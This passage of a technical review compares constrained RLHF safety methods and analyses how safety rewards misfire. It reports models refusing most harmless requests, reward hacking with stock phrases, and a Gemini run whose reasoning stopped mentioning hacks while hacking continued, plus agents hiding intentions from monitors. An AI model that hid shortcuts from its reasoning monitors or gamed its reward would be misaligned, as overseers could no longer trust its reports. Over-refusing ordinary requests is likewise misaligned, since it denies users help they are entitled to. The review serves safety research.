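*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(*c*, 0) before averaging. The average in the example above is then 0.3 instead of −0.6, and extra caution elsewhere cannot reduce it.

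In practice, RePO sorts each batch by cost. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the harmful ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight on cost grows with the average of max(*c*, 0) and never falls, up to a maximum that the developers choose. In theory, the method enforces the limit on every answer, but a language model gives almost every answer some probability, so a few harmful answers always remain possible. In a long enough run, the weight should therefore reach its maximum and act as a fixed penalty on harmful answers.

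| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

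*Results reported by Peng and colleagues. GPT-4 judged answers to a different, mostly separate set of prompts.*

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows the loophole. Its average cost was far below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers harmful. RePO did better on safety and scored higher for helpfulness with both starting models.

The comparison isn't a clean test of the max(*c*, 0) step, although Peng and colleagues treat it as one. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was a released model that other researchers had trained. On Llama, where Peng and colleagues trained both versions, RePO also reached a much lower average cost. Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger overall pressure towards safety, which a stricter limit would also have given Safe RLHF.

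### A margin for sampling error

Developers can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample of answers, and a model that meets the limit on the sample may break it in use. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside before training. Afterwards, they calculate an upper bound on the average cost from the model's answers to those prompts:

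$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of the *m* answers, *s* is their standard deviation, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t distribution. The algorithm releases the model only if *U* is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep their old model.

Suppose the limit is zero, the sample average is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 4. With δ = 0.1, the model passes on a sample of 4,000 answers, where the bound is −0.02, but fails on a sample of 1,000, where the bound is +0.06.

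The probability that the algorithm releases a model that breaks the limit is provably at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The second assumption is hard to defend when some users look for prompts that cause failures.

In 30 small trials, none of the released models broke the limit. In a separate experiment, both Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. Each of those results comes from a single run.

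HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the average, so a model can pass even if many of its answers are harmful. In the example with 10% of answers at +3 and 90% at −1, the standard deviation is 1.2, and testing 4,000 answers gives an upper bound of −0.58 on the average, so the model passes. But training may discourage such a mixture because it uses a much larger safety margin, based on the size of the training batch rather than the whole test set. With batches of 64 answers, the margin would be about 0.8, enough to push the estimate above zero.

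Chittepu and colleagues trained the method's cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's harm labels. That loss doesn't tie a cost of zero to the border between safe and harmful answers, so a guarantee that the average cost stays below zero is little indication of how many answers people would call harmful.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

Another alternative to averaging is to compare all of a model's costs with those of the reference model, from the safest answers to the most harmful. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RAD. Ideally, the trained model achieves first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that its cost at every quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile, is no higher than the reference model's.

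RAD can't optimise this condition directly, so it requires a minimum total improvement:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(0,\; Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

*Q*(*q*) is the cost at quantile *q*, *w* sets how much each quantile counts, and κ was 10 in the experiments. Putting all the weight on the highest tenth of costs, for example, focuses on the most harmful answers. Financial risk managers call this weighting conditional value at risk (CVaR).

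With equal weights, this condition is weaker than a limit on the average because the formula counts quantiles that improve but ignores those that get worse. Suppose costs fall by 12 over the safest 90% of the distribution and rise by 20 over the worst 10%. The total improvement is 10.8, which satisfies RAD, but the average cost has fallen by only 8.8, so a limit requiring an average drop of 10 would reject this model. Chittepu and colleagues note that the measure doesn't certify dominance by itself, but report that the ignored part typically shrinks towards zero as training converges.

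The choice of weights mattered in the experiments. As measured by the cost model, Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, while RAD did so 92% of the time with equal weights and 97% with CVaR weights. Of the seven weightings, five did better than Safe RLHF and two did worse.

Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had a lower cost on the worst answers but a higher average cost, which is the tradeoff its weights are meant to produce. It also scored lower for helpfulness. On a separate set of red-team prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged its answers more harmless 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's 25% of the time, with the rest tied. This advantage is small, and the two methods used different reinforcement-learning algorithms. RAD's cost model, like HC-RLHF's, was trained only on comparisons, so its count of safe answers depends on a zero point that was not set using harm labels.

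### When the multiplier falls too early

If the average cost is below the limit at the start of training, the multiplier falls before the model has learned anything about safety. This may have happened when Li and colleagues ran Safe RLHF as a baseline for GAPO. The starting model's average cost on PKU-SafeRLHF was already −1.78, and training moved it only to −1.83. Helpfulness improved, but the harmless rate ended at 68.35%, about where it had started.

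A limit of zero would explain this result, because the starting model already met it even though almost a third of its answers were harmful. At α = 0.04, an average cost of −1.78 would cut the multiplier from 1 to 0.1 in about 126 updates. A record of the multiplier during that run would test this explanation.

Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern in a more direct test. They started with a model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half its answers were harmful. Training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer, while training with RePO reduced the number of harmful answers.

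A multiplier that has fallen too far also recovers slowly, and the model can learn a good deal of harmful behaviour in the meantime. Under Safe RLHF's update rule, the multiplier changes by roughly αλ²$J_C$, so when λ is a tenth as large, it rises a hundredth as fast. If the average cost stays one point above the limit and α is 0.04, the multiplier takes about 450 updates to climb from 0.05 to 0.5, then about 32 more to reach 1.41.

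The simplest remedy is to make the limit stricter, as Dai and colleagues did when they lowered it from 0 to −3. Developers can also check the starting model's average cost and set the limit well below it.

### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

CS-RLHF, the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, does away with the changing multiplier. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit:

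$$\max_\pi\; J_R - \lambda \max(0,\, J_C)$$

Penalizing only the cost above a limit differs from subtracting a fixed multiple of the whole cost. In the refusal example, subtracting twice the whole cost reduces harmful answers to 0.1%, because going below the 1% limit still increases the reward. If a penalty of 2 applies only above the limit, the rate stops at 1%, because going lower brings no benefit. A penalty below 1.41 is too weak to enforce the limit.

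Pandit and colleagues guarantee that if every reward is between −$R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and λ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, then the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. Breaking the limit can gain only a bounded amount of reward, so a large enough penalty outweighs the gain from any breach larger than ε. However, rewards in that range can differ by $2R_{\max}$, so λ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$, twice the stated value, unless all rewards are positive.

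The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which PPO doesn't, and it omits the KL penalty that the researchers add in practice. They chose a moderate λ by experiment rather than calculating it from $R_{\max}$. The result is therefore better evidence for the form of the objective than for the safety of any particular trained model.

CS-RLHF still limits the average cost, but very safe answers can do much less to offset harmful ones. Its cost model is a classifier that gives each answer a cost between 0 and 1, so no answer can have a negative cost. If the average cost is at most 0.01, no more than 2% of the answers can have a cost of 0.5 or higher.

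Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Counting each tie as half a win, CS-RLHF won 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. On 120 unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, the new cost model rated 106 of CS-RLHF's answers and 22 of Safe RLHF's as safe.

The second result depends on the same cost model used to train CS-RLHF. When people judged the responses, the gap was usually smaller. On XSTest, they judged that Safe RLHF correctly answered or refused 400 of the 450 requests, and CS-RLHF 416. These comparisons changed both the cost model and the penalty, so they don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

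### Limits on the reward models

A constraint can also limit a reward that training would otherwise push too high. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that combine several reward models. Each model is a useful guide up to a certain score, beyond which higher scores go with worse answers. They found that these turning points depend on how the reward models correlate, so testing each model alone can give the wrong limit. They used constraints to keep each score within its useful range, and Lagrange multipliers set the weight of each reward model during training.

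This approach mainly addresses mis-scoring, in which a reward model overrates bad answers. It only indirectly limits harms that the reward leaves out. In the refusal example, capping the average helpfulness score at 0.56 would hold compliance at 28%, but the cap would apply equally to extra helpfulness from harmless answers.

### The same goal without reinforcement learning

The optimal policy for *r* − λ*c* has a known formula, so several methods try to reach it through supervised training on comparisons, without sampling from the policy during training. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) aligns a model with one goal and then the other, using DPO or KTO for each. This can work because reweighting the reference model's answers by exp(*r*/β) and then by exp(−λ*c*/β) gives the same result as doing both at once. The paper reports better helpfulness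 and harmlessness than Safe RLHF for 7-billion-parameter models. When Peng and colleagues tested the paper's released model, their cost model rated 81% of its answers safe, compared with 91% for Safe RLHF, but GPT-4 rated it the safer of the two.

SafeDPO (2025) adapts DPO to the constrained problem and learns directly from comparisons with safety labels, so it needs no separate reward or cost model. Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO, 2024) merges the helpfulness and safety labels into a single ranking and trains on it with a supervised loss.

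LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, doesn't train the language model. Chittepu and colleagues sample the model's answers to a small set of prompts, score them for reward and cost, and search for the value of λ that just meets the cost limit. Because the average cost never rises as λ increases, they can find this value by repeatedly halving the search range. When a user sends a prompt, the model generates several answers and LARA returns the one with the highest *r* − λ*c*.

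For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. Lower values broke the limit, and higher ones met it but reduced helpfulness, as the theory predicts. Separate reward and cost models scored LARA with best-of-*n* sampling as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off of all the methods.

LARA lets developers change the limit without retraining, but they must generate several answers for every prompt. It also has the same weakness as any average limit. Because it can only choose among the answers the model produces, it returns a harmful answer if all of them are harmful.

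## How safety terms misfire

Weights, gates and constraints determine how much a safety score counts, but they don't correct flaws in the score. A safety score is also a proxy, and a policy can raise it in ways the designers didn't want. The policy may refuse harmless requests, repeat phrases that score well whatever the question, or hide the behaviour that the score penalises. It may also cause kinds of harm that the score doesn't cover.

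### A model that refuses most requests

Li and colleagues trained PPO-S on harmlessness alone, with no helpfulness reward to offset the safety score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its harmless rate reached 99.48%, but its helpfulness score fell from 2.33 to −7.21 because it refused most prompts.

Part of that fall isn't a fault, because many PKU-SafeRLHF prompts ask for something harmful and even a proper refusal tends to score low for helpfulness. The HH-RLHF results are better evidence of a fault, because they come from 6,240 prompts set aside to measure helpfulness. The average score on those prompts fell from 5.75 to −2.53, so PPO-S had become much less helpful on ordinary requests too.

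In the earlier example of an innocent question, the useful answer has a cost of −1 and the refusal has a cost of −1.6, so a reward of minus the cost is 0.6 points higher for the refusal. At β = 0.05, that difference multiplies the odds of refusing by e¹², or about 163,000. If the reference model refuses the question 1% of the time, the trained model would refuse it 99.9% of the time.

One attempted fix, called Rewarded Soups, was to train a helpful model and a harmless model separately and then average their parameters. Li and colleagues tested it by merging PPO-H and PPO-S in several proportions, but models trained on both goals together gave a better trade-off across the whole range. Averaging a model that complies too often with one that refuses too often apparently doesn't produce a model that refuses the right requests.

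### Human comparisons with too few bad refusals

A reward model can cause blanket refusal even when nearly all its training data is about helpfulness. When Mu and colleagues first ran PPO with human safety data, that data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons. The fine-tuned model still refused every safe request in their evaluation set, while achieving a perfect safety score.

The researchers traced the failure to their instructions. They had asked annotators to collect varied answers to each prompt, but hadn't said how many safe prompts should include a refusal for the annotators to mark down. Only about a third of the safe prompts included one. There were just as many prompts that called for a firm refusal as safe prompts, and each of them had a highly rated refusal. The reward model's training data therefore contained about three highly rated refusals for every poorly rated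 one.

On safe prompts, the resulting reward model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. This near-tie didn't itself reward refusing, but it barely penalized it either, so the refusals that PPO was reinforcing on unsafe prompts could spread to safe ones.

To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A reward model trained on the corrected comparisons no longer led PPO to refuse everything. The resulting policy is the Human-PPO baseline described earlier, which still refused about 15% of safe requests in the human evaluation.

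Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the rules directly penalise the policy for refusing a safe request. In one variant, Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness score from all safety-related prompts and kept only the rules. Over-refusal rose only slightly, whereas PPO-S, whose reward had no such rule, refused most prompts.

The rules still need a competent grader. With smaller grader models, safety stayed about the same but over-refusal increased. The researchers think weak graders mainly encouraged refusal, which is easier to recognise than a good answer to a borderline request.

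### Phrases that score well whatever the question

A safety score can also reward fixed wording. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number. The number would not have helped users in other countries, but a reward model trained on such rankings could learn to favour it for everyone.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of failure in models that answer questions about images. They distinguish three types:

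- *Decision hacking* means choosing the wrong action because the reward favours it, such as refusing a harmless question.
- *Evidence hacking* means mentioning objects in the image to collect a bonus without using them to answer.
- *Reward-form hacking* means settling on a template that scores well for any input.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using GRPO. Their main task mixed harmless questions with risky ones that the model should refuse. The simplest reward used each prompt's risk label and checked the answer for refusal phrases:

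| Prompt | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

This reward is deliberately lopsided. If a model can't tell whether a prompt is risky or benign, refusing earns more on average whenever the chance of risk is above one in three. With equal stakes, the threshold would be one in two. Refusing therefore earns more on average even for some prompts that are probably benign.

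A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of answers it classed as hacking, including needless refusals, stock phrases and generic replies. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, counting only prompts where the training reward scored the new answer above the supervised model's. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacking, and 30 of those 40 are among the 60 answers whose reward rose. The first rate is 40% and the second is 50%, so hacking is more common where the reward rose.

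The second rate exceeded the first in several runs, at both 2 and 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning was creating new failures, which goes a little too far because the supervised model may have failed on the same prompts too. Directly comparing the two models' answers gives stronger evidence. With the simplest reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's training reward kept rising while its answers fell 0.98 points below the supervised model's on a 10-point quality scale.

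The researchers tried two fixes. The first rewarded words from a reference answer. The second also rewarded words from a list of things visible in the image and penalised words found in neither source.

| Model size (parameters) | Risk label only | With reference answer | With reference answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
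| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

*Reward hacking rates on prompts with clear risk labels, as reported by Yao and colleagues.*

Reference answers helped at every model size and turned the average change in quality from a loss into a gain. The largest model with reference answers did best, improving by 0.22 points on average, but that average hid the 26.4% of prompts on which it gave a worse answer than the supervised model.

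The image keywords appear to have slightly increased reward hacking. The list had 19 items on average, and naming five of them earned about half the maximum bonus, whether or not they were relevant to the answer. Each increase in the hacking rate is about the size of the sampling error on a test of 320 prompts, though the rate rose at all four model sizes.

Yao and colleagues blame the failures under the simplest reward mainly on its incentive to refuse. This explanation fits the ambiguous prompts better than the benign ones, where answering earned three points more than refusing. Every answer also lost 0.01 points per word, and the simplest reward did not depend on an answer's content, so a vague reply of six words scored higher than a careful one of 100. Some of the hacking probably consisted of such empty answers.

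In a separate stress test, the researchers gave one exact refusal sentence +5 points regardless of the prompt, and any other answer at most +1. They tested GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which measures each answer against the average of the others in its group. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% at 8 billion parameters.

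They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But GRPO also raised the reward most slowly in the smallest model, so part of its advantage may be that training ended before the model had fully learned the template. The test didn't include PPO.

### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

A reasoning model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is about to cheat, so a developer might want to penalise that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

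Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

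If hacking itself rose by 26%, these figures imply that hacks the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. The much larger fall in hacking-related terms suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although the solutions were getting worse.

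A simple example shows why the penalty had this effect. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and a penalty of 1 applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut that the reasoning mentions then earns 0, less than an honest attempt, but a silent one still earns 1. Training therefore favours silent shortcuts, and the model doesn't have to discover them because about one hack in nine was already silent at the start.

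Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. In the second run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, which could have happened anyway if the tasks rewarded shortcuts.

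Google's models may also be unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models, even weaker ones, do better than OpenAI's on a test of this ability, so the size of the effect may differ in other companies' models. But the problem also occurs outside Google. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward could make agents better aligned under light optimisation, but under heavier optimisation they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

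Despite these results, penalising what a model says can still make sense when the text itself is the harm. If a model writes instructions for making a poison, a penalty that removes the instructions removes the harm. But a thought about cheating is only evidence of the harm, so a penalty can remove the thought while the model keeps cheating. Much the same happened in the booking simulation, where a filter against false claims led the model to talk users out of booking.

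Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone keeps it more useful for detecting misconduct, but it can still be incomplete, as shown by the hacks at the start of the run that the reasoning didn't mention. A penalty for shortcuts is safer if it depends on the solution itself, for example on extra tests that the model can't see.

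### Kinds of harm outside the safety score

A safety term makes the reward account for some harms, but usually not all of them. Mu and colleagues used rules that covered only four areas of harm. They describe this policy as a simplified example and say that a real product needs many more categories. Their safety tests applied the same policy, so good results are weak evidence that a model avoids other harms, such as leaking private information or giving bad medical advice.

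Safety training can also reduce a kind of harm in one setting but not in another. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment on coding tasks that allowed cheating, the researchers later gave the misaligned model ordinary safety training with chat prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when working as an agent. Similarly, the search agents described earlier still refused harmful requests in words while sending harmful queries.

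Combinations of text and images are another weak point. Yao and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. Ren, Nakov and Naseem found that vision-language models gave safe and useful answers to dual-use requests less than 13% of the time. Palaskar and colleagues found that 34% of errors on image-and-text pairs occurred even though the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own. A safety score that checks each part separately could miss harm that arises only in combination. These figures don't show how much of the problem comes from gaps in training, because a model can also learn poorly from examples it has seen.

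Safety training sometimes carries over to new prompts. PPO-S was never trained on HH-RLHF, yet 99.83% of its answers there were harmless. But a model that refuses most prompts will look safe on almost any kind of harm, so a high harmless rate can't show whether a model has learned the harder skill of telling harmful requests from harmless ones in an unfamiliar area.

### How evaluators can catch these failures

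Evaluators need to measure over-refusal alongside harm, and how they combine the two can change which model ranks higher. Li and colleagues averaged the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, PPO-S averaged 2.92 and its starting model 2.06, even though PPO-S refused most prompts. Mu and colleagues' F1 score avoids this problem. Their first human-data run avoided unsafe answers 100% of the time but needless refusals 0% of the time. The two rates average 50%, but their F1 score is zero.

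Helpfulness and harmlessness should also be measured on different prompts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al.) used the same red-team prompts for both, which can't show whether a model has stopped helping with ordinary requests. Li and colleagues' GPT-4o evaluation used separate sets, but small sets can miss rare failures. A model that gives harmful answers 3.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none on their 83 red-team prompts.

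The test prompts should not appear in training, and the judge should be as independent of the reward as possible. Mu and colleagues kept their training and test prompts separate. Because their main automatic grader resembled the training reward, they also used other classifiers and human evaluators. They averaged results over five checkpoints near the end of PPO to smooth out fluctuations within a run, but this doesn't show how much a second run would differ.

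Yao and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to keep a judge independent. They used Qwen3-VL-235B to evaluate answers to both safety and chart questions, but for chart questions they also used it during training, to reward answers supported by the image. The hacking rate on charts fell from 10.0% to 8.5%, which they present as evidence that a reliable check of the image helps. But the model may have scored better simply because it was trained against the same judge. The policy, reference answers and judge also came from the same model family, Qwen, so they may share blind spots.

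Developers should check the reward model on safe prompts as well as harmful ones before reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues could have caught the failure of their first human-data run this way, because their reward model barely distinguished refusals from helpful answers.

Concealment needs a different test, because a judge that reads only a model's explanation will miss what the model leaves out. Evaluators can look for shortcuts in the solutions and then count how many the model mentions in its reasoning, as Google did.

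Developers could find gaps in coverage by leaving one category of harm out of safety training and then testing the model on it. PKU-SafeRLHF would suit this experiment because it labels 19 categories of harm. Repeating the experiment for each category would show which protections carry over and which have to be trained directly, provided the test also includes harmless requests on the same subjects.
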